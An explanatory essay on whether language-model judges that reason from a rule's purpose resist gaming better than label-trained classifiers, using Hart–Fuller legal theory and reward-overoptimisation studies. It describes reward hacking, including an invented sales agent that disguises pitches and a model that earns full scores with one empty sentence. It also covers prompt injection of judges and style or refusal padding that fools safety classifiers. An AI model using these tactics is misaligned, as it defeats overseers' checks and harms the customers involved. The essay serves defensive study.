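# Purpose-reasoning language-model judges and label-trained classifiers as guards against gaming

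## What are the two kinds of guard, and what is it to game them?

A guard is whatever decides, case by case, whether an AI system has broken a rule. It may block a message before it goes out, or it may score the system's behaviour during training, which gradually leads the system to do more of whatever the guard approves. Many rules depend on a word such as "harmful", "promotional" or "vehicle" without specifying everything the word covers, so the guard has to decide how broadly to apply it.

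A label-trained classifier is a guard model trained on examples marked "violation" or "no violation". It outputs a verdict or a score, and it never receives the reasons behind the rule. A purposive judge is a language model given a rule and told to decide cases by the rule's purpose as well as its wording. The best-known defence of judging by purpose comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who argued in 1958, against H.L.A. Hart of Oxford, that nobody can apply a rule without some grasp of its purpose. Whether a purposive judge is harder to game than a classifier depends partly on what "gaming" means, since people use the word both for finding a loophole in a rule and for fooling whoever applies it.

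### An invented example

Suppose, as an invented case, that a software company uses an AI agent to write to its existing customers. The company forbids the agent to send "promotional" messages, because customers have complained about pressure to buy. In training it also rewards the agent for every upgrade that a customer takes out after hearing from it. Early on the agent writes "Upgrade today and save 20%", and the guard blocks the message. Some weeks later the agent is writing messages like this:

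> Account update: at your current rate of use, your storage will be full in nine days. Files may stop syncing after that. Plus accounts don't have this limit. Please review your plan by Friday.

The message is a sales pitch, even though it includes no price or product praise and every statement about storage could be true. The only remedy it includes is a paid plan, and it relies on the kind of pressure the customers complained about, since nothing happens to the account on Friday.

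A label-trained classifier scores a message by its wording, using patterns learned from, say, 20,000 old messages that staff had sorted into two piles. Discounts, exclamation marks and admiring adjectives are common in the "promotional" pile, while the other is full of usage figures, dates and headings such as "Account update". The new message resembles the second pile, so it probably gets a low score and goes out. The score might be higher if the staff had put a few disguised sales messages in the promotional pile, because a classifier can pick up any pattern that the labels contain. The classifier is not given the sentence about sparing customers pressure. The staff may have had that sentence in mind as they sorted, but it can affect the classifier only through their labels.

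A purposive judge receives the rule, the reason for the rule and the message. It can therefore use the reason to examine why the deadline is Friday, what a customer loses by ignoring the message, and why a notice about storage mentions only the paid remedy. A competent judge would probably classify the message as promotional in the sense the rule is meant to cover. But it might take the heading at face value, and the agent might later find a plausible excuse for the Friday deadline.

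Conversely, the classifier may well block a message that the purposive judge has grounds to pass, such as a notice telling a customer that her card has expired and that her plan, at $12 a month, will lapse on Friday unless she renews. The price, the word "renew" and the deadline all make the notice look like a sales message, but the judge can take into account that the customer already wants the plan and needs to know it will lapse.

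### Open texture

The company could define "promotional" more tightly, say as any message that names a price, a discount or an offer. That definition misses the storage message and wrongly includes the expired-card notice. A longer definition would fix these two cases but still get others wrong.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that even careful drafting cannot prevent this. *Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert, 2020) explains his argument and how it entered legal theory. Waismann held that when people define a concept, they limit it only in the respects that concern them at the time. A chemist defines gold to distinguish it from other metals, perhaps by its spectral lines. If someone then found a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, but also emitted a new kind of radiation, the definition would not settle whether it was gold, because nobody had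 considered such radiation. Most empirical concepts, he argued, leave some cases unsettled however carefully anyone defines them, a property he called "open texture."

Open texture is different from vagueness. A vague term, such as "bald", has borderline cases that everybody can already foresee. Open texture is the ever-present possibility that even a precise term will become vague when something unexpected happens. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, complains that a generation of law professors has confused the two. He also distinguishes rules that are vague throughout, such as a speed limit that requires only "reasonable" and "prudent" driving. Among rules for AI systems, a ban on "harmful" answers is close to Schauer's speed limit, whereas a ban on naming prices is fairly precise but still open-textured.

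The standard legal treatment of the problem is Hart (1958), *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, which imagines a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words must have a core of settled meaning, made up of standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate rules at all. Around the core lies what he called a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances and lack others. Logic cannot decide these cases, so somebody has to choose, and Hart thought that a sound choice rests on some view of what the law ought to be.

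Hart also described a bad way of choosing. A judge thinks of a standard vehicle, notes that it normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself, and then uses those features as the test for "vehicle" in every context. The judge must then keep out an electric toy car and let in a bicycle, whatever the consequences for the park. Hart was writing about people, and his judge checks three features, whereas a classifier weighs many by degree. The comparison is still useful because both methods use features of familiar examples to decide an unfamiliar one and ignore the reason for the rule.

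Three years later, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, Hart took over the phrase "open texture" and explained that lawmakers cannot escape it because they do not know all the combinations of facts that the future will bring. This also leaves their own aim partly unsettled. Whoever banned vehicles from the park wanted peace there even if it meant keeping out cars and buses, but never considered whether it was also worth keeping out children with electric toy cars. A guard that judges by purpose may therefore be relying on a purpose that has gaps of its own.

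Builders of legal expert systems, the rule-based programs that dominated research on AI and law from the 1970s to the 1990s, ran into the difficulty in practice. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) illustrates it with the park rule. An engineer can let the officer at the gate decide what counts as a vehicle, or can write into the program in advance that a bicycle is one. The advance definition saves the officer a decision, but when a small boy arrives with his bicycle, an officer who would have let him in has no easy way to make an exception.

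Hart expected awkward cases to come from nature and from human inventiveness. An AI agent in training is another source, and a fast one. It may produce thousands of variants of a message, and it gains whenever one of them succeeds in a way the definition left open.

### Fuller's reply

Fuller answered Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. He accepted that some cases are hard and others easy, but he rejected Hart's account of the easy ones. As Fuller understood that account, a judge facing a standard instance just applies the word, and considers purpose only when the case falls in the penumbra.

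Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that people use a rule's purpose from the start. They can apply the park rule to a car without hesitation, and without wondering whether it treats Fords differently from Cadillacs, because they can see roughly what the rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out whether the rule exists to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot, so nobody needs to choose between those aims. People reason about the purpose so quickly in such cases that they seem to be reading a word off a list.

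He changed the facts to bring it into the open. Some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it is an eyesore and invoke the ban on vehicles. By the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", the truck seems to fall in the core rather than the penumbra, yet few people would feel sure that the rule keeps it out.

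His other example is a law that sets a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police bring two men before the judge. One is a passenger who was asleep at three in the morning, sitting upright on a bench, because his train was late. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the officer arrived before he fell asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fines the man with the blanket and releases the passenger has been unfaithful to the law, and he plainly expected the answer to be no.

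Another of Fuller's examples is more important to the argument, though fewer people remember it. It is a fragment of a statute: "All improvements must be promptly reported to". Until the sentence is finished, "improvements" means almost nothing. If the report goes to the head nurse, the word refers to improvements in patients, and if it goes to the town planning authority, it refers to buildings. Fuller said a reader works out the meaning by asking, "What can this rule be for?"

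Fuller's claim covers every case, including those that seem plain, because deciding that a rule applies already involves having its purpose in view. This is stronger than the common advice to consult the purpose when the text is unclear, but narrower than people sometimes think. Fuller thought that wording matters and that the structure of a statute limits what a judge may do to serve its purpose. Those limits come up again with the objections to purposive reading. According to Schauer, what Fuller meant by "purpose" is closer to what a reasonable person would see a reasonable law as serving than to whatever the drafters had in mind.

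Schauer thinks that Fuller identified a real problem but explained it badly. Hart never claimed that single words carry the meaning of a rule, and his point survives if one speaks of whole sentences. The truck is also a poor example, because someone can say that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, and then text and purpose agree. The station is a better example, because the passenger was physiologically asleep and redefining the word would not change that. Schauer's main objection is that the truck example works only because "vehicle" means something before anyone asks about the rule's purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, no one would have thought of the rule. If meaning came wholly from purpose, text and purpose could never conflict, and Fuller's own examples would lose their point.

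That objection seems right, and it is compatible with judging by purpose. A purposive judge needs the wording to have its own meaning so that it can detect when the wording and the purpose differ. Hart later conceded that a legal system could draw the line between core and penumbra by purpose instead of by ordinary meaning. On Schauer's reading, the remaining dispute was whether law must work that way or merely may. The designer of a guard does not have to resolve this, because a company can decide that its rule against promotional messages is to be read by its purpose. It is still an open question whether a guard will read the rule that way reliably when the agent gains from the guard's mistakes.

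### Four combinations of text and purpose

An act can violate a rule's words, its purpose, both or neither. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) sets out these four groups to test whether people follow a rule's words or its purpose. It takes the names of two groups, overinclusion and underinclusion, from an earlier book by Schauer. In its example, a man called John puts up a sign forbidding shoes in his flat to keep the floor clean. The last column below applies the same scheme to the invented sales agent, with "promotional" defined as naming a price, a discount or an offer.

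| Group | Against the text? | Against the purpose? | John's flat | The sales agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Yes | Yes | Dirty boots | "Upgrade today and save 20%" |
| Off-topic | No | No | Clean bare feet | A notice that a password has changed |
| Overinclusion (text only) | Yes | No | Brand-new shoes | The expired-card notice with its $12 price |
| Underinclusion (purpose only) | No | Yes | Muddy bare feet | The storage "update" that sells |

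A loophole is the purpose-only case. Whoever uses one stays within the wording and defeats the point, as the visitor with muddy feet does.

Fuller's most famous example, the memorial truck, belongs to a different group, the text-only cases, along with the snoring passenger. The rule's wording forbids them, but its purpose gives no reason to. Reading by purpose makes a judge more lenient in these cases and stricter with the man with the blanket, who is the purpose-only case. A guard could easily be lenient towards the passenger without being strict towards the man with the blanket, so evidence that a language model would admit the truck is weak evidence that it would stop the storage message.

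Whether a guard has made a mistake can depend on whether an act that violates a rule's purpose, but not its wording, counts as a violation. On a strictly textual view, the visitor with muddy feet has broken no rule, and a guard that passes him has done its job. A "miss" is a violation that the guard passes, so a guard can have misses in the purpose-only group only if someone has first decided that acts in that group are violations. A company instructing its own software would naturally decide that they are, since it cares about the customers and has no reason to protect the agent's freedom to exploit bad drafting. Two experiments that decide this differently can report different miss rates for the same guard.

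### Exploiting the rule and exploiting the judge

The storage message exploits a fault in the rule itself. Even the most careful reader would pass the message if told to follow only the wording of the company's definition.

Suppose the agent sends "Upgrade today and save 20%" and adds a line at the bottom stating that the compliance department has already cleared the message. If a language-model judge approves the message because of that line, the agent has exploited the judge, since no careful reader of the rule would agree with the verdict. The same is true of a string of odd characters that happens to lower a classifier's score, and of a message that wins approval because its style resembles the judge's own writing. The technical literature calls it prompt injection when a language-model judge treats text inside the material it is judging as an instruction, and self-preference when the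 judge scores its own or its model family's writing above equally good writing by others.

Fuller's argument applies only to loopholes. Someone who knows why the rule exists has a reason to object to the storage message, but that knowledge does not help detect a forged clearance from the compliance department unless the judge also treats claims inside the message with suspicion. A purposive judge could close most of the loopholes in a rule and still be easy to fool. It is perhaps easier to fool than a classifier because, unlike a classifier, it follows instructions in ordinary language.

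The two are harder to tell apart with a label-trained classifier. It was given only labeled examples, so it applies the boundary it learned from them instead of the written definition. When it passes the storage message, the company's definition may be at fault and the labels may have reproduced it faithfully, or training may have missed a distinction that the staff had drawn. Finding out which requires checking the definition and the labels, because the verdict is the same in both cases.

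### How training turns a verdict into a target

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The model, called the "policy" in the technical literature, produces an output. A scoring procedure assigns the output a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. If a guard's verdict is part of the score, training moves the model towards whatever the guard approves, including anything it approves by mistake. Reward hacking means gaining a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

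A small calculation with invented figures shows how strong the effect can be. Developers often add a penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour. With a common form of that penalty, the best possible outcome of training gives each output a new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β sets the weight of the penalty. In this example, the sales agent starts with honest updates in 90% of its messages and sales messages in the other 10%, and the guard catches 99% of the sales messages. An honest update earns a reward of 1. A sales message earns 0 if the guard catches it and 3 if it gets through, because it brings in upgrades. The value of β is 0.25.

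| Kind of message | Share before | Reward | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest update | 90% | 1 | 23% |
| Sales message that the guard catches | 9.9% | 0 | 0.05% |
| Sales message that the guard misses | 0.1% | 3 | 77% |

Before the agent trained against it, the guard stopped 99% of the sales messages. Afterwards, the same guard stops fewer than one in a thousand, because the agent now writes almost none of the kind it catches. A guard's accuracy on ordinary messages is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on messages from a model that has trained against it.

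The formula gives the end point of training, which real training may not reach. The agent has to produce a winning message before the algorithm can reinforce it. It will easily find a message that it produces once in a thousand attempts, but may never find one that it produces once in a billion. Every classifier and judge makes some mistakes, and their effect on training depends on how often the agent finds them and how much reward it gets when it does.

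### What comparisons tend to mix up

A small classifier trained on 20,000 labels might be compared with a large language model that receives the rule and its purpose and writes a page of analysis before its verdict. If the large model proves harder to game, the reason could equally be the purpose, the analysis, or the model's size. These properties are separate, so a fair comparison changes one at a time.

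A guard may receive labels, the text of the rule, or the text together with its purpose. Hart described the difference between the first two. If a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to copy him, the boy has to work out which details matter, such as which hand to use or whether the hat must go under the seat. If the father instead says that every man and boy must take off his hat, he tells his son what matters. Hart added that stating the rule helps less in doubtful cases, where it does little more than mark out a clear example for comparison. He also noted that the boy copes with examples as well as he does because he already knows roughly what adults care about.

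Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking whether "No vehicles in the park" covers bicycles and children's bikes, without telling it the rule's purpose. Its answer began with the question of what problem the rule was meant to prevent, and listed several candidates. Bicycles would often be included if the aim was to protect pedestrians, but were less likely to be if it was to keep out noise and exhaust fumes. This was a single conversation, but it suggests that a judge given only the text may supply a purpose of its own, and that the verdict can depend on which purpose it supplies. That makes the step from text to purpose hard to isolate, so an experimenter who wants to find out what a stated purpose adds has to run the same model with and without it.

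A reasoning judge writes out intermediate steps before it decides, but those steps may not concern purpose. They might only check the message against the definition, clause by clause. A language model can also be given the purpose and answer with just yes or no. An experiment on reasoning judges is therefore not necessarily an experiment on judges that consider purpose.

A larger guard model may recognise a disguised sales message simply because it knows more about how people sell things. Developers can also train a large language model on labels, which produces a classifier with much of a judge's knowledge but none of its instructions. That classifier is a better comparison for a purposive judge than a small one, because both can start from the same underlying model. The guard's capability also matters relative to the agent's. A judge that copes with a weak sales agent may fail against one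 skilled enough to write disguised messages the judge can't recognise.

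## Why can a classifier fitted to labelled examples be gamed?

An agent can game a label-trained classifier because training leads the agent to write new messages that the labels don't cover. The classifier still has to score these messages, and it will score some of them too generously.

### From labels to blind spots

The sales company's 20,000 labelled messages are a sample of what its staff and early software used to write. Hardly anyone was trying to get a message past a filter then, so the sample contains plenty of blunt sales talk but little that is disguised.

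Training adjusts the classifier until its scores separate the two groups of labelled messages. It can use any feature that helps separate them, including ones the staff never thought about. If none of the labelled messages contains a false deadline, the classifier can fit the labels perfectly and still ignore false deadlines.

AI developers often collect labels by having people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains this method for statisticians. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to give better answers higher numbers. This reward model is a label-trained guard that outputs a score instead of a yes or no. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers, the standard formula for the probability that a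 person prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). When people choose the first answer three times in four, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 1.1. The formula uses only the choice, so two people who prefer the same answer for quite different reasons supply the same label.

A classifier's scores are most reliable for outputs that resemble the labelled ones. For less similar outputs, the classifier has to extrapolate, and it will score some too low and others too high. These errors don't cancel out during the agent's training, because the agent learns to produce fewer of the outputs that the classifier underrates and more of those it overrates.

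### What repeated attempts do to a small miss rate

Suppose the classifier passes 2% of the messages that violate the rule. An agent that tries one such message will probably fail. If it tries 100 variants, and the verdicts on them are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the agent has about an 87% chance of finding one that passes. With 35 variants, its chance is already slightly better than half. If the classifier passed only 0.1% of violating messages, the agent would need about 690 variants to have the same chance, which is still a small number for a training run.

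Real verdicts are rarely independent, because variants that differ by a word or two mostly get the same verdict. In the extreme case, the classifier passes every variant on 2% of topics and none on the others, so 100 attempts on one topic have only a 2% chance of producing a pass. But an agent in training learns from earlier attempts. If the guard gives a score, a message that nearly passes gets a higher reward than one that falls far short, and later attempts build on it.

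The consequences of failure also matter. A company can suspend a deployed agent after its first blocked message, which leaves the agent one attempt with a 2% chance of success. In training, the agent loses very little when a message is blocked, and it can learn from the reward which variants got through.

The simplest way to use repeated attempts is best-of-n selection, in which a model produces n outputs, the guard scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Unlike reinforcement learning, this doesn't change the model, but both methods put the same kind of pressure on the guard by favouring whatever it scores highest.

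### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising against a learned reward model affects true quality. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised a language model against the smaller models, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

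They plotted the true score against the distance the language model had moved from its starting point. Their measure of distance was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the outputs the optimised model now produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R(d) is the true reward, counted from zero at the starting model, the curves are:

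- for best-of-n selection, R(d) = d(a − b d)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. a governs the early gains, and b governs how strongly further optimisation reduces them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the chosen answer is no better on average than one picked at random. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. This curve can't be right very near the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

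The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve's prediction held.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Random noise in a reward model makes the true gains smaller than the gains in its scores, but noise alone wouldn't make true quality fall. They think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike the labelled ones. For instance, if longer answers were always better among the labelled examples, the reward model will keep favouring length after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more labels generally helped, although reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the true score available at a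 given distance. They warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

The experiment leaves out labelling errors and deliberate manipulation. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, but a company's staff may have mislabelled some disguised sales messages. The language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a guard deliberately, and Gao and colleagues cautioned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

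Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on labelled comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem, since the labels still cover only part of what the language model can produce.

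The other extension concerns the number of labels, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Adding labels does not help if K is too small. With too few labels, raising K is useless or even harmful. When K is large enough not to limit the gain, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

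They tested the rule over that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it fitted well. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, but growth proportional to M or to its square root fitted far worse. Labels therefore seem to bring steeply diminishing returns, at least for best-of-n selection and the idealised form of reinforcement learning they tested. However, the proof assumes that the comparisons carry no information about any answer outside them. Real classifiers generalise to some extent, and a guard that was also given the reason for a rule would have information that the proof leaves out.

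### A training run with high scores and wrong answers

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three openly available ones for mathematics: two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion. A Skywork score estimates the solution's chance of success. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so its score for a solution is that of the worst step.

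The researchers first edited existing solutions and measured how the scores from the two 7-billion-parameter models changed. Rewording, lengthening or shortening a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1, as it should with a good guard. They then attached solutions to the wrong questions or inserted false assumptions, and many of these solutions still scored high. The paper's main text reports that Skywork caught the swapped questions and Qwen mostly missed them, but the averages in its appendix show a slightly larger drop for Qwen. Neither set of results shows that either model reliably catches both swapped questions and false assumptions.

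Next they searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process. For the small Skywork model, the best string raised the average score on eight solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and it worked almost as well on eight solutions to problems from another year. The larger Skywork model's scores rose only slightly, and Qwen's fell.

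Finally, they trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with one of these guards as the only source of reward. With the small Skywork model as the guard, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The problem is that the reward rose so far without a matching rise in accuracy, since low accuracy alone would prove little on problems this hard for so small a model.

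To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.25 before training and 0.64 after, and rewording lowered it to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The rest of the gain survived rewording, but it didn't necessarily come from correct mathematics.

By the end of the run against Qwen, the trained model answered every problem with one sentence and then stopped: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no wrong step, so it deserves full marks under a rule that only penalises wrong steps. In this report's terms, that is exploiting the rule, and anyone who knew that the purpose was to solve problems would reject the reply. The Skywork run looks more like exploiting the judge, because the guard overrated a style of writing. The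 Qwen model had also resisted the search for token strings better than the others, but that did not protect it in this run.

### Changes of style alone

The small Skywork model's susceptibility to style became obvious only under optimisation. In the workshop paper *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found similar errors without any optimisation. They had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. A human annotator who checked the rewritten answers agreed almost perfectly with the original labels.

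The paper's most quoted figure is a rise of 0.24 in the false negative rate, or miss rate, of the classifier from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. That classifier missed 6 of 50 harmful answers (12%) in their original form and 18 (36%) when they read like stories. The other guards responded differently, and the bullet points made almost no difference to any of them. The researchers also tried a deliberate attack, placing long harmless refusals before and after each answer. The table gives the miss rates.

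| Guard | Original answers | Rewritten as stories | Refusals added before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate guard on the original answers and the easiest to fool with added refusals. The test had only 50 harmful answers, so small differences in the table mean little, but chance doesn't explain a change from one miss to 50.

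Eiras and colleagues call all four guards "judges". They are language models that their developers fine-tuned to detect harmful content, so here they are closer to label-trained classifiers. The researchers also tested one general-purpose judge, Selene Mini, which received a written standard for harmfulness. They didn't test it on changes of style, so the 0.24 doesn't show whether a prompted judge would do better. When they added a note to each answer telling the judge to call the answer safe, Selene Mini's miss rate rose from 6% to 90%, but it also began to flag 90% of the harmless answers. The note seems to have reversed its verdicts rather than made it label everything safe.

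### Retraining, uncertainty and robust optimisation

When the sales company discovers the storage message, it can label a few hundred similar messages and retrain the classifier. Gao and colleagues calculated that repeated retraining, with the training divided into k rounds and a freshly trained reward model in each, would add b d log k to the final true reward if a and b stay the same from round to round. Since this gain grows with the logarithm of k, three rounds would bring nearly half the benefit of ten.

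*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated the process with a gold model supplying the labels. Overoptimisation became less severe with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimisation never disappeared. Developers can also look for exploits before the agent finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes how to train a second language model to produce unusual answers that the guard scores highly and another reward model scores very low. Developers can then add those answers to the guard's training examples.

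Retraining works only if someone recognises the exploit. In a simulation, the gold model identifies it by definition, but in the sales company a member of staff has to see that a true statement about storage is a sales pitch. To do so, they need some understanding of why the rule exists, and their judgement then becomes another label for the classifier.

Another defence is to distrust scores that rest on little evidence. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-n selection by subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each score before choosing the highest. Estimating the uncertainty is difficult because an ordinary reward model gives no principled measure of it, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026). Developers can estimate it by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree.

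Hahami and colleagues show that the usual ways of combining such scores are special or approximate cases of one cautious formula, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where r is a score, E averages over the models, and a smaller β is more cautious. Suppose three reward models give a message scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. A very large β gives the plain average, 0.63, a very small β gives the lowest score, 0.1, and a β of 0.25 gives 0.36.

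The reported results are encouraging. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives unreliable scores less influence on training, and reports less reward hacking in experiments on three datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents, but in grid worlds, which are simple simulated environments very different from a language model writing to customers. The method also has an obvious gap, because if no labelled message contains a false deadline, three classifiers trained on those labels may all confidently miss one, and their agreement will wrongly suggest certainty.

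Robust optimisation leaves the guard alone and changes what the agent trains for. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the guard's score has a known correlation with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference model, such as the agent before training. Many possible true rewards fit that assumption. They train the agent to do as well as it can under the worst of them, which amounts to maximising

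c P − √(1 − c²) √(χ² − P²)

Here c is the correlation, P is the agent's average score on a scale where the reference model's scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and χ² is another measure of how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the reference model's. The first term increases with the score, and the second is a penalty that increases with distance. The penalty has about half the weight of the score when c is 0.9, and more than twice the weight when c is 0.4. The true improvement is at least as large as this quantity, as long as the assumption holds and the agent does nothing that the reference model would never do.

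They tested the method on simulated traffic, a pandemic, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering grid world and a language-model task. It achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that also penalises distance. In the language-model task, where a model of 70 million parameters gave the scores and one of 8 billion defined the true reward, it also had a better worst case than a group of reward models. The method optimises worst-case return, so some advantage there was expected, but its true reward was also competitive. Users still have to choose c without knowing the true reward, and the researchers say nobody has a principled way to do it. The method protects against gaming by keeping the agent close to its old behaviour, so it discourages legitimate new ways of writing to customers as well as new exploits.

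### The same mechanism in any learned guard

A language model that judges by purpose also learned from examples, although from far more than 20,000. It too misses some violations, and an agent that trains against it gains from every miss it finds. The calculation with 100 variants gives the same result for a judge that misses 2% of violations as for a classifier that misses 2%.

A judge given a rule's purpose in its instructions may not base its verdicts on that purpose. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 general language models and specialised safety judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicted with the meaning of "safe" they already applied. A case for the purpose-reasoning judge therefore also has to explain why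 reasoning from a rule's purpose would leave fewer misses or make them harder for an agent to find.

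## Why might reasoning from a rule's purpose close loopholes, and where does the argument fail?

The sales company can label the storage message once somebody has recognised it, but by then the agent may have found another disguise. A judge that reasons from the rule's purpose seems to escape this race, because the aim of sparing customers pressure is a reason to block disguises that nobody has thought of yet. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

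1. A loophole is conduct that keeps to a rule's text and defeats its purpose.
2. The purpose is definite enough to settle whether new conduct defeats it.
3. A judge that knows the purpose can recognise such conduct without having seen anything like it before.
4. The judge condemns what it recognises, even where the text permits the conduct, and is right to do so.
5. Therefore a purposive judge stops new loopholes without new labels.

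The premises require only that a rule's text and purpose sometimes diverge, which Hart's defenders accept. They don't depend on Fuller's larger claim that nobody can apply even an easy rule without its purpose. This matters because Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, saw what looked like a strong consensus for Hart among the theorists who had reargued the 1958 debate. Premise 1 is a definition, so the objections are to the other three.

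### A loophole that a court closed

Courts have tested this argument in tax law for about a century, because taxpayers gain from gaps in the rules and pay specialists to find them. The standard American case is the Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935).

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another company, and she wanted to sell those shares. If her company had handed them to her directly, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. But the Revenue Act of 1928 charged no tax when a shareholder received shares as part of a "reorganization", which it defined to include a company's transfer of assets to another company that its shareholders controlled. So Gregory set up a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, and dissolved the new company six days after creating it, which left her holding the shares. The new company never did any other business.

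In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), the Second Circuit ruled against Gregory on appeal. The judges accepted that facts could fit the dictionary definition of every term in a statutory definition and still fall outside what Congress meant. They said a sentence can mean more than its separate words, as a melody is more than its notes. The US Supreme Court agreed that the plan conformed to the terms of the statute but was not the kind of reorganization the statute was meant to cover.

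The Court ruled against Gregory because her transaction was not the kind the provision was for, not because she wanted to save tax. It repeated that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits. A judge of the sales agent's messages needs to make the same distinction. The agent gains from every upgrade, so a judge that treated the gain as proof of a violation would also block the honest notice about an expired card.

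Many legislatures have since written the idea into statutes. Prebble's *General anti-avoidance rules* collects more than sixty such provisions. They share a basic form that puts premise 4 into statutory language: an arrangement made to avoid tax doesn't reduce the tax, even if it complies with the specific rules.

### A purpose has gaps of its own

The company has to put its purpose into words, and "sparing customers pressure to buy" is open-textured too. Suppose some customers let an AI assistant read their mail and manage their subscriptions, and the agent starts writing to the assistants. A customer who never sees the message feels no pressure, but she pays for an upgrade she might have refused. The stated purpose doesn't settle whether the message is acceptable. Adding a sentence to explain the purpose would help with this case but leave others open. This is an objection to premise 2,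 which requires a definite purpose.

In reply, a rule's purpose may be unclear in different cases from those its text misses. The storage message falls outside a definition based on prices, discounts and offers, but most people would clearly count it as pressure. If a definition misses 10% of sales messages and the purpose is unclear for an independently chosen 10%, only 1% are both missed by the definition and unclear under the purpose. If the purpose merely restates the definition, the gaps coincide and the figure stays close to 10%. A stated purpose therefore helps to the extent that it adds information. An agent in training will still search for the remaining 1%, so the reply supports a weaker version of premise 2, in which the purpose settles many new cases but not all.

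### Which purpose?

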